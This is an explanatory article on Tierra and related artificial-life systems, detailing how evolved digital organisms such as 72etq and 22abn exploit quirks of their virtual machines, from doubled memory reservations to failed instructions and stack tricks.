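# Digital organisms that exploit unintended behaviour of their virtual machines and simulators

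## Evolving programs and the software they run on

A digital organism is a computer program that copies itself, with errors, and competes with other copies for processor time and memory. It runs inside a virtual machine, software that imitates a computer. Researchers in artificial life, the field that builds such systems, use them to study evolution because they can repeat a run, stop it at any point and read the full genome of every living organism in it. In related work, researchers evolve bodies, robot controllers or game-playing agents inside a simulator, software that computes a physical world step by step.

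People who write virtual machines and simulators have intended rules in mind, such as that an organism may write only in its own memory or that a body may not gain energy from nothing. The finished software also has regularities that exist only because of how somebody happened to write it. These are called implementation quirks, whether or not they count as errors, and evolving programs often come to depend on them. An exploit is a behaviour that gains offspring or score from an implementation quirk. The word does not imply intention, since many of these organisms are only a few dozen instructions long.

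### How an organism lives in Tierra

Thomas Ray, an ecologist then at the University of Delaware, built the virtual machine Tierra in 1990. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, he gives three reasons for not letting his programs evolve directly on a real computer. Self-copying code that mutates could become a virus that nobody can eradicate. A system tied to one machine goes out of date with that machine. Ordinary machine languages are also brittle, meaning that almost any random change to a program breaks it. Tierra's language has only 32 instructions, so a mutation turns one legal instruction into another.

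Each organism has its own virtual processor, which repeatedly fetches the instruction at the address in the instruction pointer, decodes it, executes it, and moves the pointer on by one. The processor also has four registers (slots that hold one number each), a flag that records errors, and a stack with room for ten numbers, where the last number put in is the first to come out. Instructions don't contain numbers, so a program that needs the number 4 has to make it by setting a register to zero, flipping the lowest bit to get 1, and shifting left twice.

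Jumps also work without addresses. Two of the 32 instructions do nothing when executed, and programs use short runs of them as labels, which Ray calls templates. A jump instruction followed by the pattern 0001 makes the processor search outward through memory for the nearest complementary pattern, 1110, and continue executing from there. Ray borrowed the idea from molecules, which bind by matching shapes, without any record of each other's position.

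All organisms live in one shared memory, the soup, which in most of Ray's runs held about 60,000 instructions. A run begins with one hand-written program, the ancestor, 80 instructions long, 48 of them template pieces. Ray wrote it to debug the virtual machine and gave it no ability except replication. The ancestor replicates like this:

1. It searches for the templates that mark its beginning and its end, and subtracts one address from the other to get its own length.
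2. It asks for a block of memory of that length. This is memory allocation: the virtual machine reserves the block, and from then on only this organism may write there.
3. It copies itself into the block one instruction at a time, counting down until nothing remains.
4. It executes a divide instruction. The parent loses the right to write in the block, and the offspring receives a processor of its own.

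The first replication takes 839 executed instructions and each later one 813, because the parent does not measure itself again.

Allocation protects a block only against writing, so any organism may read or even execute another's code. Ray compares this arrangement to a semi-permeable cell membrane. He defines an organism's size as the length of its allocated block, which usually equals the length of its genome.

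Tierra's virtual processors have to share one real processor. The scheduler, called the slicer, keeps the organisms in a circular queue and gives each in turn a number of instructions to execute. The experimenter can make that number the same for every organism, which favours short organisms because they need fewer turns to finish a copy. The experimenter can also make it proportional to the organism's size raised to some power, and a power of one favours neither short nor long organisms.

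Starting from a single ancestor, the soup fills with about 375 organisms and their half-finished offspring within about 400,000 executed instructions. When it reaches a set level, typically 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper starts killing organisms from the top of a second queue, which newborns join at the bottom. An organism moves up one place when it causes an error and down one place when it succeeds at either of two difficult instructions, provided in each case that its neighbour's error count allows it. A killed organism loses its memory reservation and its place in both queues, but its code stays in the soup until something overwrites it.

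Tierra introduces variation in three ways. It flips a random bit somewhere in the soup about once per 10,000 instructions executed. It also flips a bit in a copy about once per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so an 80-instruction genome is miscopied about once in every 12 to 31 offspring. Finally, instructions occasionally execute incorrectly, so that an increment adds two or zero instead of one.

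*Tierra Simulator V5.0* (Ray, 1998) explains, line by line, a debugger screen that shows one organism partway through copying itself. The organism is 45 instructions long and begins at address 12,595. It has 19 instructions left in its current time slice, has reserved 45 places for an offspring at address 30,199, and has about seven instructions still to copy. Its instruction pointer is at 12,572, 23 places before its own first instruction, because the organism is a parasite that has no copying code and is running a neighbour's.

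Chris Adami, Titus Brown and Charles Ofria later built Avida, a system modelled on Tierra in which each organism has its own memory space. As in Tierra, a run starts from a hand-written ancestor, but Avida executes an organism's code faster if the organism performs certain computations, such as testing whether two numbers are equal.

### Selection with and without a score

Tierra does not score its organisms. Selection happens there only because organisms that copy themselves sooner or survive longer leave more descendants. In most evolutionary computing, the experimenter instead writes a fitness function, a score that decides which candidates reproduce. For a legged robot, it might be the distance walked before a fall. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares this to a breeder picking the fastest horses, and compares selection without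 a score to natural selection.

The two kinds also differ in what does the copying. Under a fitness function, the candidate is usually passive data that the surrounding software copies if its score is high enough. In Tierra, the copying routine is part of the genome, so mutations can change how an organism reproduces, including how much memory it requests and when it stops copying. Avida combines the two approaches, because experimenters decide which computations are rewarded with extra speed, but the organism still has to copy itself.

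Ray argued that selection by a preset score could never be as creative as natural selection, and that simulations confined to preset genes and scores were dead ends. His argument does not hold for the narrower matter of exploits, since many of the examples that Lehman and colleagues gathered come from experiments with quite simple fitness functions. A score limits what counts as success but not how a candidate achieves it, so candidates can exploit any quirk that affects the score.

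### Bad goals, unforeseen consequences and coding errors

When an evolved program does something its designers did not expect, three different things may have happened, and people easily run them together.

- **The goal was badly stated.** Karl Sims, who evolved block-built creatures in a simulated world in 1994, scored them on average ground speed and got tall, rigid bodies that fell over.
- **A correctly coded rule had a consequence nobody foresaw.** Tierra's template search does not stop at the edge of an organism's own block, and so parasites can run their neighbours' copying code.
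- **The code was wrong.** In Sims's simulator, a creature that knocked two of its own corners together in a certain way set off a fault in the collision code and shot into the air.

Sims's falling towers obeyed his simulated physics, and they scored well because a falling body moves fast. He fixed this by letting each body settle before scoring began. The leaping creatures moved in a way that his physics was supposed to rule out, so he had to repair the simulator. Ray made no repairs, because he had deliberately allowed programs to read and execute each other's code. He presented the parasites, along with the hosts that evolved resistance to them, as one of his main results.

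Even Tierra's parasites may not have been entirely unforeseen. Ray writes that the operating system determines whether pairs of organisms can have relationships such as parasite and host, so by the time he wrote the paper he saw the general possibility as part of the design. But he had not expected results so soon. According to Lehman and colleagues, he thought he might tinker for years before anything interesting happened, and complex ecologies appeared the first time Tierra ran without crashing.

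The three are also not always easy to tell apart. A programmer can correctly code a standard approximation to the laws of motion, and the approximation can still give a fast-moving body energy that it would not have under the real laws. The code then implements the formula correctly but gets the physics wrong. Lehman and colleagues think that badly stated goals are probably the most common source of surprise in the field, though they give no count. Implementation quirks, by contrast, lie in the underlying virtual machine or simulator, and they can matter even in a system like Tierra, where nobody has stated a goal.

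### Why selection turns up quirks

A mutation changes an instruction, the virtual machine executes the changed program, and the program leaves more descendants than its rivals, fewer, or none. The outcome depends only on what the virtual machine's code does when it runs, not on the designer's description of that code, so a population can come to exploit a quirk without anything in it looking for one.

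Human programmers who learn a machine from its manual mostly write programs that use it as the manual describes. Random mutation, which isn't guided by the manual, produces programs that call instructions in a senseless order, with the wrong numbers in the registers, or straight after another instruction has failed. Nearly all of these programs do worse than their parents, but if one does better because of a regularity the manual leaves out, its advantage is just as real as one gained from documented behaviour.

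The number of trials is large. A status display in Ray's manual, dated April 1992, shows 1,007 births per million instructions, with the virtual machine executing 23,256 instructions a second, or about 23 births a second. The 356 organisms then alive had 178 different genomes. Over several days of running, Ray saved 29,275 distinct genotypes. This count includes only genotypes that replicated, so the total number tried was higher.

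Small advantages also compound. Suppose a mutant leaves 5 per cent more offspring per generation than the others. Its numbers relative to theirs grow by a factor of 1.05 each generation, and by 1.05<sup>100</sup>, or about 131, over 100 generations. One mutant among 375 organisms would then make up roughly a quarter of the soup, ignoring the considerable chance that a lone mutant dies early through bad luck. At the pace in that 1992 display, 100 generations took just under half an hour. A quirk that gives an advantage of a few per cent, which a programmer might never notice, can therefore change the makeup of a population within an afternoon.

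Software of this kind has many quirks. Ray warned users that his code might contain bugs, and called the original virtual computer "very poorly designed" except in the features that make programs evolvable. When he replaced all of the virtual processor's code in August 1991, he made the new code behave exactly like the old, including its design faults, for historical reasons.

Selection is still an unreliable way to find flaws in software, because it reaches only programs that are a few mutations away from one that already works. Ray ran Tierra repeatedly with the same settings but different random numbers, under conditions that favoured short genomes, and the genomes stopped shrinking at different lengths. The shortest he saw had 22 instructions, while other runs stopped at 27 or 30 however long he left them. An exploit that appears in one run may never appear in the next, so a run without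 exploits is no evidence that the software has no quirks.

### The 2018 collection

For decades, most stories of this sort spread by word of mouth. A researcher who found a population exploiting a bug would fix the bug, rerun the experiment and publish the second result. To record these stories, Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to the field's mailing lists. They received 90 submissions and published 32, which represent the work of more than 50 researchers. Their paper is the main written record of such cases. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, including Ray and Sims, so the accounts come from the people who ran the experiments.

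The 32 anecdotes collected by Lehman and colleagues cannot show how often such exploits happen. The organisers asked for surprises and kept about a third of the submissions, which they describe as a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody knows how many experiments ran over the same years without incident. The collection also leaves out exploits that nobody noticed or understood, since researchers who mistook an exploit for an honest result had nothing to submit. Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution, but they leave measuring it to future work and suggest a survey of practitioners. Their conclusion may well be right, and experienced people in the field evidently believe it, but a selected set of stories cannot establish it.

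The stories are better evidence about mechanism. Many go back to technical papers, some of which let a reader check the account directly. Ray, for example, printed the ancestor's full code beside listings of evolved organisms, with comments explaining most of the instructions. A patient reader can follow those programs through the processor cycle by hand.

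## Tierra: gaining processor time by reserving unused memory

Ray let one run of Tierra continue for fifteen billion instructions without following it in detail. At the end he took one organism from the soup and worked through its code, which had two features that the ancestor lacked. One was loop unrolling, a technique that human programmers use to speed up repetitive code. The other was an instruction that doubled the memory the organism reserved for its offspring, which also doubled the processor time the offspring would receive.

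The organism is called 72etq. Ray names organisms by size and a three-letter serial code, so the ancestor is 80aaa. The number is supposed to be the count of instructions in the genome, but 72etq has only 36. It reserves 72 places for each offspring, and Tierra records the reserved space as the organism's size. The letters etq would make it the 3,215th genotype recorded at that size, so reservations of 72 were probably common in the run, though Ray does not report how many of the others held so little code.

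### The rule for dividing processor time

When the slicer gives each organism a turn of size<sup>p</sup> instructions, where size is the length of its genome, the organism executes size<sup>p−1</sup> instructions per turn for each instruction in its genome. With p = 0.9, a genome of 80 instructions has twice as much work to do as a genome of 40, but its turn is only 1.87 times as long, so it falls about 7 per cent behind. With p = 1 the two stay level, a setting Ray calls "size neutral".

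That neutrality holds only if size measures how much code an organism has to copy. The slicer uses the length of the allocated block, which for the ancestor equals the length of the code it copies. But the block's length depends only on the number in a register when the organism executes the allocation instruction, and mutations can change that number.

An organism's size is the length of the memory block it was born in, so a parent that reserves too much memory gains no processor time itself. Its offspring gain the time, and because they inherit the same code, they also reserve too much for their own offspring. The block doesn't keep doubling in size, because each organism measures its own code, which is 36 instructions long, and reserves twice that length.

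### How 72etq copies itself

After measuring itself, 72etq has the number 36 in a register. It then executes a shift left, which doubles the number by moving every binary digit up one place, from 100100 (36) to 1001000 (72). The next instruction requests a memory block of that length.

The same register then serves as the counter for copying. The ancestor subtracts one from it for each instruction copied and stops at zero. Starting from 72, that method would copy the whole genome and then 36 more instructions from whatever came after it in memory. The copying loop of 72etq subtracts six for every three instructions copied. This is its first pass, reconstructed from Ray's listing:

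| Operation | Counter afterwards |
|---|---|
| Copy an instruction | 72 |
| Subtract one, twice | 70 |
| Backward jump with no template (Ray labels it junk) | 70 |
| Subtract one | 69 |
| Advance both addresses, copy an instruction | 69 |
| Subtract one | 68 |
| Advance both addresses, copy an instruction | 68 |
| Subtract one | 67 |
| Flip the lowest bit | 66 |
| Leave the loop if the counter is zero | 66 |
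| Advance both addresses, jump back to the top | 66 |

Flipping the lowest bit of an odd number subtracts one from it. A doubled number is always even, and five subtractions make it odd, so the flip always works as a sixth subtraction. Twelve passes bring the counter from 72 to zero and copy 36 instructions.

The arrangement also works only if the genome's length is a multiple of three. With 35 instructions, the counter would start at 70 and eventually go from 4 to −2, skipping the zero that ends the loop.

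The copy loop in 72etq is unrolled, meaning that it copies three instructions per pass instead of one. The ancestor executes ten instructions for each one it copies. Four of them copy the instruction, subtract from the counter, and advance the two addresses. The other six are the test for zero, the jump back, and four template instructions that the processor passes through. 72etq executes the first four three times per pass but the other six only once, for a total of 18 instructions per pass, or six per copy.

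The 22-instruction organism from Ray's other runs also needs six instructions for each one it copies, without unrolling. It uses an ordinary loop with no template pieces in its path. But three of the 18 instructions in 72etq's unrolled loop are extra subtractions, which it needs only because it doubled the counter. Without them, the loop would need 15 instructions per pass, or five for each one copied. Ray doubts that a human would write the loop in this style.

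### What the doubled reservation was worth

An otherwise identical organism that reserved only 36 places and did without the extra subtractions would execute 36 × 5 = 180 instructions to copy itself. At 36 instructions per turn, it would need five turns. 72etq executes 36 × 6 = 216 instructions, but at 72 per turn it needs only three turns. Ray expresses the same result by saying that, relative to its rivals, the organism uses only three instructions for each one it copies. These figures exclude work done outside the loop, which would widen the gap because 72etq also completes that work in half as many turns.

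While it is copying, an organism holds its own block and one for its offspring, so 72etq occupies 144 places when it needs only 72. The soup therefore has room for only half as many of these organisms as it would if they reserved only the memory they needed.

Reserving unused memory mostly harms other organisms. When memory runs short, the reaper kills organisms from the top of its queue, which may not include the one that made the large request. But the extra processor time goes to that organism's offspring, so selection can favour doubled reservations even when they make the whole population less efficient.

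Once every organism receives a double turn, none has an advantage over the others, and the extra subtractions are wasted work. If we count only the work in the loop, a million executed instructions would then produce about 4,600 births, compared with about 5,600 if all the organisms reserved 36 places and left out the subtractions. But a mutant that went back to 36 would be outcompeted, because it would need five turns to reproduce while its neighbours needed three.

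### Where the shift may have come from

Since Ray examined an organism from the end of the run, nobody knows in what order its features appeared. The doubled subtractions could not have come first, because a counter of 36 would have run out after 18 copies, leaving the offspring with half a genome.

The shift could have come first without much harm. An organism with only the shift would copy 72 instructions, half of them useless. At five executed instructions per copy, this takes 360 executed instructions, or five turns of 72. Copying 36 instructions in turns of 36 also takes five turns, so with a power of one the useless copying doesn't increase the number of turns needed. Later mutations that made the counter fall faster could then have removed the useless copying while keeping the larger turn. This history is plausible, but there is no record of the intermediate organisms.

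A mutation can also easily produce a shift in the right place. Tierra encodes the shift as 00011 and one of its two template instructions as 00001, so flipping a single bit turns the template instruction into a shift. The ancestor has three of these template instructions between the code that calculates its length and the code that requests memory. Flipping the right bit in any of them doubles the request, but it also damages the template, which marks where the organism should return for its next replication.

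In another run, Ray found organisms that used the same shift to calculate their length correctly. They had lost the template that marks the end of the genome, so they subtracted the address of the template at their beginning from that of another in the middle, which gave half their length, and then shifted left to double it. The block they reserved fitted their code. If a descendant had gone back to measuring its full length but kept the shift, it would have reserved twice what it needed. Ray does not connect the two cases, and they may be unrelated. Because the shift occurs in both, identifying the exploit requires comparing the size of the reserved block with that of the code copied into it.

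Doubling may have happened often. In Ray's table of saved genotypes, 7,399 have size 80 and 3,229 have size 160, while no size from 122 to 155 has more than eleven. Organisms that doubled their memory requests would produce this second peak, but so would genomes made of two copies of a shorter one. The table gives only sizes, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Size-proportional time in other runs

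Most of Ray's long runs used a power of one. In these runs, he also let organisms search for templates up to 10,000 instructions away, so that large organisms could evolve if size brought any advantage. The soup held organisms with sizes in the eighties for between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions. Then sizes of about 400 to 800 took over within one or two million instructions. Ray never saw these populations return to small sizes or grow much larger. They went through long stable periods broken by chaotic episodes, and at the most chaotic times no organism produced offspring even of its own size.

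Ray does not explain the jump. Readers also cannot tell how much of it was working code, because the sizes he gives are block lengths and he printed none of the large genomes.

Russell Standish, a mathematician at the University of New South Wales, reports a more drastic result in *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra* (2006). With a power of one, organisms grew rapidly until one organism occupied more than half the memory. It then had no room for an offspring of its own length, and the soup died.

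Standish also asked whether longer organisms were more complex. His estimate of complexity was roughly the number of instructions whose identity affects how an organism fares against the others recorded in its run. By this measure, the organisms in an earlier run had grown longer without becoming more complex, because they were filling up with what he calls junk.

For the 2006 paper, Standish tried powers from 0.9 to 1 in steps of 0.01. He knew from earlier work that powers below 0.9 led to shorter genomes. He ran each power twice, once with Tierra's usual random numbers and once with numbers drawn partly from physical noise in the computer. Each run was to last ten billion instructions in a soup of 131,072 places. Every run at a power of one ended early because the soup died. The most complex organisms appeared at about 0.95 to 0.96, and one had nearly twice the ancestor's complexity. Standish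 describes the experiment as a small pilot study and did no significance tests, so the location of the peak is uncertain. The deaths at a power of one are harder to attribute to chance, since they occurred with both sources of random numbers and agree with his earlier experience.

Part of the reason organisms grow even under a size-neutral rule may be that copying is not their only work. After its first replication, the ancestor needs 813 instructions for each offspring, about ten for each of its 80 instructions and 13 more. At twice the length, with the same 13, it would need 1,613. With turns of 80 and 160 instructions, the two would need 10.16 and 10.08 turns per offspring. The longer organism is ahead by a little under 1 per cent because the 13 fixed instructions are spread over more code. Neither Ray nor Standish gives this explanation, and it may not be the main one, but an advantage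 of that size can matter over hundreds of generations. If the explanation is right, even an organism that fills its whole block gains slightly from useless length.

### Limits on allocation

Tierra's documentation describes two limits that are relevant to 72etq. Both appear in *readme.t2* (1992), a documentation file for an early release, and Ray's 1998 manual gives the same values and reasons for them.

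The first limit makes a memory request fail if it exceeds three times the size of the parent. The stated reason is that mutants might otherwise request the entire soup, and the reaper would kill most of the population to make room. This limit would not have stopped 72etq. The first organism to double its request would have requested twice its own size, which is allowed. Its offspring, born in blocks of 72, would have requested 72 again, which is no more than their own size.

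The limit would still have allowed further doubling, because it compares the request with the size of the parent's block, not the length of the parent's code. An organism in a block of 72 could request 144. If it had 36 instructions and made enough extra subtractions, it would execute eight instructions per copy and finish in two turns.

The other limit prevents a parent from dividing until it has copied instructions equal to at least 70 per cent of its own size into the offspring's block. According to *readme.t2*, mutants would otherwise produce large numbers of empty cells. An organism of size 72 would have to copy 51 instructions, but 72etq copies only 36. If the software behaved as documented, this limit would have prevented 72etq from reproducing, so the fifteen-billion-instruction run presumably had a lower limit or none.

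Neither document mentions 72etq in explaining the limits, and there is no sign that Ray introduced them because of it. The early release included 72etq's genome, described as "a phenomenal example of optimization through evolution", and a sample settings file with the 70 per cent limit switched on. The description credits the unrolled loop but doesn't mention the doubled reservation. The sample settings also gave every organism the same average turn regardless of size, so a large reservation would not have gained it any extra processor time.

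The 70 per cent rule reduces the possible gain without removing it. An organism with 36 instructions could still reserve 51 memory locations, about 40 per cent more than it needs, although a single shift can't produce that number. Ray also points out that the rule is based on the number of copying operations, not on where the copies go. A parent could satisfy it by writing to the same location repeatedly.

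By 1998 an experimenter could also force every organism to reserve the same amount of memory as its parent. Ray lists this setting as a way of helping to stop evolution. The setting would have blocked the first doubled request, but a lineage already using blocks of 72 could have kept reserving blocks of that size.

### Whether this was a bug

The slicer's code worked as Ray had written it, and he knew that an organism's block only "usually" matched its genome. The organism held the memory it received extra time for, much as a plant that covers more ground collects more light without exploiting a fault in physics. Ray described 72etq's doubled reservation as an adaptation that let the organism "garner twice as much energy", and he reported no repair.

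However, a power of one was meant to favour neither large nor small organisms, and here it favoured small organisms in large blocks. 72etq received the same processor time per reserved memory location as other organisms but twice as much per instruction in its genome, so whether the rule failed depends on which measure one uses. Ray's description of the slicer refers to genome size, as does his 1998 manual. Read literally, that description was false for 72etq, although the code had not malfunctioned. By doubling its reservation, 72etq therefore exploited a quirk of the implementation, which counts as a bug only if the documentation, rather than the code, defines the rule.

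Making the code match the description would not have been simple. The number of instructions copied is a poor measure of genome length because an organism can copy junk or write repeatedly to one place. Counting the instructions executed would exclude junk, but parasites execute code that belongs to their hosts. Tierra could record which instructions ran and whose they were, but Ray warned that this slowed a run substantially. Rewards in Avida that depend on genome length present the same difficulty, as do timing tests of automatically generated code for graphics processors.

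Ray's software included another way of allotting time, based loosely on photosynthesis. The virtual machine picks random places in the soup, compares the instructions there with a fixed pattern, and gives the organism at each place a turn whose length depends on how well they match. Places in larger blocks would still be picked more often, so an organism could gain by reserving more memory than it needs. But the unfilled half of its block would contain only instructions left by earlier occupants, which would add to its time only as far as they happened to match the pattern.

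## Tierra: failed instructions, stack tricks and leftover code

The organism 72etq evolved in a run where larger organisms received longer turns. 22abn (0022abn in Ray's listing) is the smallest self-replicating organism whose code he printed from runs that favoured short genomes. It has 22 instructions, compared with the ancestor's 80, and executes 146 instructions to make its first copy, compared with the ancestor's 839. It arose from a parent of the same length on 2 January 1991, about 437 million instructions into its run. At its peak it made up 12 per cent of the population.

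### The code of 22abn

In the table, A and B are the organism's two address registers. The counter is a third register, which first holds the genome's length and then the number of instructions still to copy.

| Line | Instruction and its ordinary purpose | Use in 22abn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Template piece 0: label | Marks the beginning |
| 1–2 | Search backward, with template 1: find a label | Finds line 0 and puts the address just after it in A |
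| 3 | Divide: release a finished offspring | Fails on the first pass, works on later ones |
| 4 | Subtract the counter from A: arithmetic | Moves A back to line 0 |
| 5 | Copy A to B: save an address | Stores the start address in B |
| 6–7 | Search forward, with template 0: find a label | Finds line 20 and puts the address of line 21 in A |
| 8 | Add one to A: arithmetic | Moves A past the last instruction |
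| 9 | Subtract B from A: arithmetic | Puts the length, 22, in the counter |
| 10 | Allocate: reserve memory | Reserves 22 places and puts their address in A |
| 11 | Push B: save a register on the stack | Stores a destination for line 16 |
| 12 | Template piece 0: label | Marks the top of the copying loop |
| 13 | Copy an instruction from address B to address A | The same |
| 14 | Subtract one from the counter: arithmetic | Counts down the copying |
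| 15 | Test for zero: choose between two paths | Skips line 16 until the counter is zero |
| 16 | Return: go back after a call | Jumps to the beginning |
| 17–18 | Add one to A and to B: arithmetic | Advances both addresses |
| 19–20 | Jump backward, with template 1: repeat code | Goes back to line 12 |
| 21 | Copy an instruction | Never executed; ends the template at line 20 |

These steps reproduce Ray's figures exactly. A newborn executes lines 0 to 12, which makes 13 instructions. It then makes 21 full passes through the loop, at six instructions each, and a final pass of only four, ending with the return. Three more instructions bring it to the divide that releases its first offspring, for a total of 146. Each later replication takes 142. The totals fit only if the return lands on line 1, one place past the stored address. Skipping line 0 does no harm because it is only part of a template.

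Some parts of the code have two uses. For example, template piece 1 at line 20 gives the jump its destination and is also the end marker that the search at line 6 finds. Line 21 is a copy instruction, but any instruction that isn't a template piece would do. Without it, the next organism's first instruction could extend the template at line 20. The ancestor uses four-piece templates at twelve sites, as Ray (1995) describes in *The Tierran Ancestor*.

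### A divide instruction that fails once

The ancestor executes divide after copying itself, but in 22abn divide is the fourth instruction. A newborn reaches it before reserving any memory for an offspring, so the instruction fails. According to Ray's 1998 manual, an instruction that encounters an error condition generally does nothing except set the error flag. The processor moves on to the next instruction, and the organism measures and copies itself. The return instruction then sends the processor back to the top, where it reaches divide again with a complete copy waiting. Ray's saved record for 22abn shows one error during the first replication and none during the second.

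Placing divide near the top saves code. If it stood after the loop, the organism would need one jump out of the loop to reach it and another to start again, but in 22abn the return replaces both jumps.

The error moves the organism one place towards death in the reaper queue. Ray (1995), in *Mortality*, explains that the queue makes fundamentally flawed programs rise to the top and die. But 22abn commits its error only once in its lifetime, however many offspring it has. A soup of 60,000 places that is 80 per cent full holds about 1,090 organisms of this size and their unfinished offspring, so the error moves 22abn up one place in a queue of roughly that length. Ray does not name the two difficult instructions that move an organism back down, but they are probably allocation and division. If so, a single offspring could make up for the error.

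Avoiding the error would probably put the organism at a greater disadvantage than making it, because every extra instruction in the genome adds at least six executed instructions to each replication, or about 4 per cent of the 142. The reaper queue works better against organisms that fail repeatedly, such as parasites with no host nearby, whose calls to a copying routine keep producing errors.

Tierra was designed both to tolerate failed instructions and to penalise them, but the penalty was too small to outweigh the benefit of a shorter program. Ray noted the failure in his comments on the code but did not report changing the virtual machine because of it.

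### A return without a call

In Ray's instruction set, call stores an address on the stack and jumps to a routine, and return takes the address off so that the program can continue from where it left off. The ancestor uses both instructions to run its copying routine, which pushes three registers onto the stack at the start and restores them at the end.

22abn has no call instruction. It pushes its own start address onto the stack, copies itself, and then executes a return, which jumps back to that address. This works because return uses the number on top of the stack regardless of how it got there. In the 1998 manual's instruction table, return uses the same underlying routine as the instructions that pop a number from the stack into a register. Each replication pushes one number and pops one, so the ten-place stack never overflows.

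An ordinary jump would be worse here because it needs a template. The zero test skips only one instruction, so the processor would have to run through the template on every loop. Even a one-piece template would raise the number of instructions executed per copy from six to seven. A jump with a one-piece template also couldn't reach the beginning, because the search would stop at line 12, which is closer and has the same label as line 0.

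Human programmers use the same trick on ordinary processors. It depends on return being a plain jump to whatever number is on top of the stack, though it breaks no rule about what an organism may do. If Tierra had stored return addresses separately from other data, 22abn would have failed but the ancestor would still have worked.

### A number left in the counter

Line 4 subtracts the counter from A to step back over the template at the beginning. That template is one piece long, so the counter must hold 1. The ancestor, whose templates have four pieces, uses four instructions to make the number 4, but nothing in 22abn's code explicitly makes a 1.

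The number probably comes from the search at line 1. Thearling and Ray (1994), in *Evolving Multi-cellular Artificial Life*, print an organism from a later version of Tierra that begins with the same kind of search and subtraction. According to their comments, the subtraction removes the template size, although no earlier instruction in the listing calculates that size. They also report that organisms in these runs became faster partly by exploiting "the side effects of some instructions".

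Ray does not explain in his comments on 22abn where its 1 comes from, but his counts support the same explanation. The counter is at zero when the copying loop ends. If the search left it at zero, line 4 would subtract nothing, B would point to line 1, and the second offspring would be 21 instructions long, without its opening label. But Ray recorded 22 instructions copied both times.

If this is right, a search finds an address, which is what it was included for, and also leaves the template's length in the counter. That value saves 22abn at least the two instructions it would need to make a 1.

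Such shortcuts account for only part of the difference from the ancestor. The ancestor has 48 template pieces and 32 other instructions, while 22abn has 5 and 17, so 43 of the 58 instructions lost were template pieces. The shorter genome reduces the work by a factor of 3.6, and more efficient copying by a further factor of about 1.6.

### Code left by dead organisms

Tierra does not erase the memory of dead organisms, so other organisms can read, overwrite or execute what remains. The 1998 manual describes optional protection against reading and executing, but the version Ray distributed had only write protection switched on. Each check slowed the virtual machine, and he thought people were unlikely to use any other kind. Unerased memory later also caused trouble in tests of machine-written code for graphics processors.

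A sample screen in the manual shows that contact with free memory was common, at least in that run. It lists genotypes of one size, five of which have marks recording what they had done. All five had executed instructions in free memory, and all five had copied instructions out of it while running another organism's code. The marks do not show whether any of those instructions ended up in a living offspring.

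Ray found that once a community was complex enough, it kept evolving even with mutations and faulty instructions switched off. He attributed this to parasites that were "sloppy replicators" and moved pieces of code between organisms, sometimes rearranging genomes on a large scale. He wrote that nobody had worked out the mechanism, but thought the parasites probably could not distinguish living code from dead or half-copied code.

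Ray's parasite 51aao, for example, descended in one step from the 45-instruction parasite 45aaa, with seven instructions of unknown origin in place of one. A bit flip can't add instructions, and a faulty instruction during copying typically adds or drops only one, so the seven may well have come from elsewhere in the soup. The insertion also contributed to 51aao's success, as it could live alongside a host that resisted 45aaa, while the fourteen other parasites of size 51 that Ray tested against that host could not invade.

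Tierra's rules allow such transfers in several ways. For example, a parasite looking for a copying routine might find the nearest match in the remains of a dead host, partly overwritten by a newer organism. Its processor would execute the first part of the old routine and then continue into the new code with its registers unchanged. If the new code changed the address in register B, the rest of the offspring would be copied from somewhere else. Ray did not trace such a case, so it is only a possibility.

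In a later account of Tierra, Thearling and Ray mention that programs exchange segments through "a spontaneous sexual process", but they do not explain how. Ray eventually added operations to the virtual machine for inserting, deleting and exchanging segments deliberately, because the spontaneous exchanges were haphazard and unreliable.

For ecology experiments, Ray needed populations that did not evolve. Switching off mutation was not enough when parasites were present, so he also required organisms to breed true. The 1998 manual describes a setting that makes division fail if the offspring's genome differs from the parent's. This blocks offspring with shuffled genomes but does not prevent the shuffling.

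### Parasites and shared code

Some organisms in Tierra are parasites that reproduce by running a neighbour's copying code. They needed no flaw in the software, because Ray deliberately let organisms execute each other's code. A single bit flip in the ancestor can produce the first parasite. The flip changes the label of the copying routine from 1100 to 1110, which is the label for the end of the genome. The mutant therefore measures its length as 45 and produces 45aaa, an offspring without a copying routine. When 45aaa calls the missing routine, the search continues into neighbouring organisms, typically as far as 200 to 400 instructions away, and the processor runs whichever copy it finds. Some hosts later evolved to take over the parasites. Instead of returning to its caller, their copying routine jumps to code that loads the host's own address and length into the parasite's registers,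 and from then on the parasite's processor copies the host.

### Labels that span two organisms

After those hosts had driven the parasites extinct, organisms of 61 instructions appeared that could reproduce only near others like themselves. Ray links this to selection for shorter genomes. The organisms' templates had shrunk from four instructions to three, which left only eight possible patterns, and cooperation let them use one template where they would otherwise have needed two.

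The 1998 manual separately describes two ways they cooperated. In one group, an organism that had finished copying jumped to a label at the end of a genome instead of the beginning. If a similar organism lay just before it in memory, the search found that neighbour's end label. The processor then ran off the end of the neighbour and into the beginning of the first organism, where it needed to go.

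Members of the other group searched for an end label that none of them had. When two of them lay exactly side by side, the last template pieces of one and the first pieces of the next formed that label. The search accepted it because it reads the soup as one continuous row of instructions and ignores the borders between memory blocks.

Ray had ended the ancestor with a dummy instruction to keep the templates of neighbouring organisms from running together. This instruction was part of the ancestor's genome rather than a rule of the virtual machine, so descendants could lose it. The method also failed if there was any gap between the two organisms. The first method tolerated a gap, and Ray thinks this is why it prevailed. Organisms of 27 instructions still cheated by settling between the cooperating neighbours and capturing the processor as it passed from one to the other.

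### Useless code that kept the length right

Thearling and Ray used a version of Tierra in which an organism could have several processors, each with its own full turn. They wrote an ancestor with two processors, each copying half the genome. After about 215 million clock cycles, organisms with four processors took over. They reproduced about 30 per cent faster, although their genomes had grown from 44 instructions to 52.

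Fifteen of those 52 instructions did nothing useful, which leaves 37 for the working algorithm. Over the rest of the run the genome shrank to 48, then 44, then 40 instructions, and Thearling and Ray found exactly the same algorithm at every length. The organism of length 40 therefore still carried three useless instructions, and the comments in its listing mark them.

The organisms carried three useless instructions because of how they divided the copying among four processors. They calculated each processor's share by shifting the binary digits of their length one place to the right, twice, which divides by four and discards any remainder. With 37 instructions, each processor would copy nine and the offspring would lack the last one. The three extra instructions bring the length to 40, which divides evenly. Removing just one of them would break replication, even though none of them contributes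 anything when a processor executes it.

### Lost migrants in the networked version

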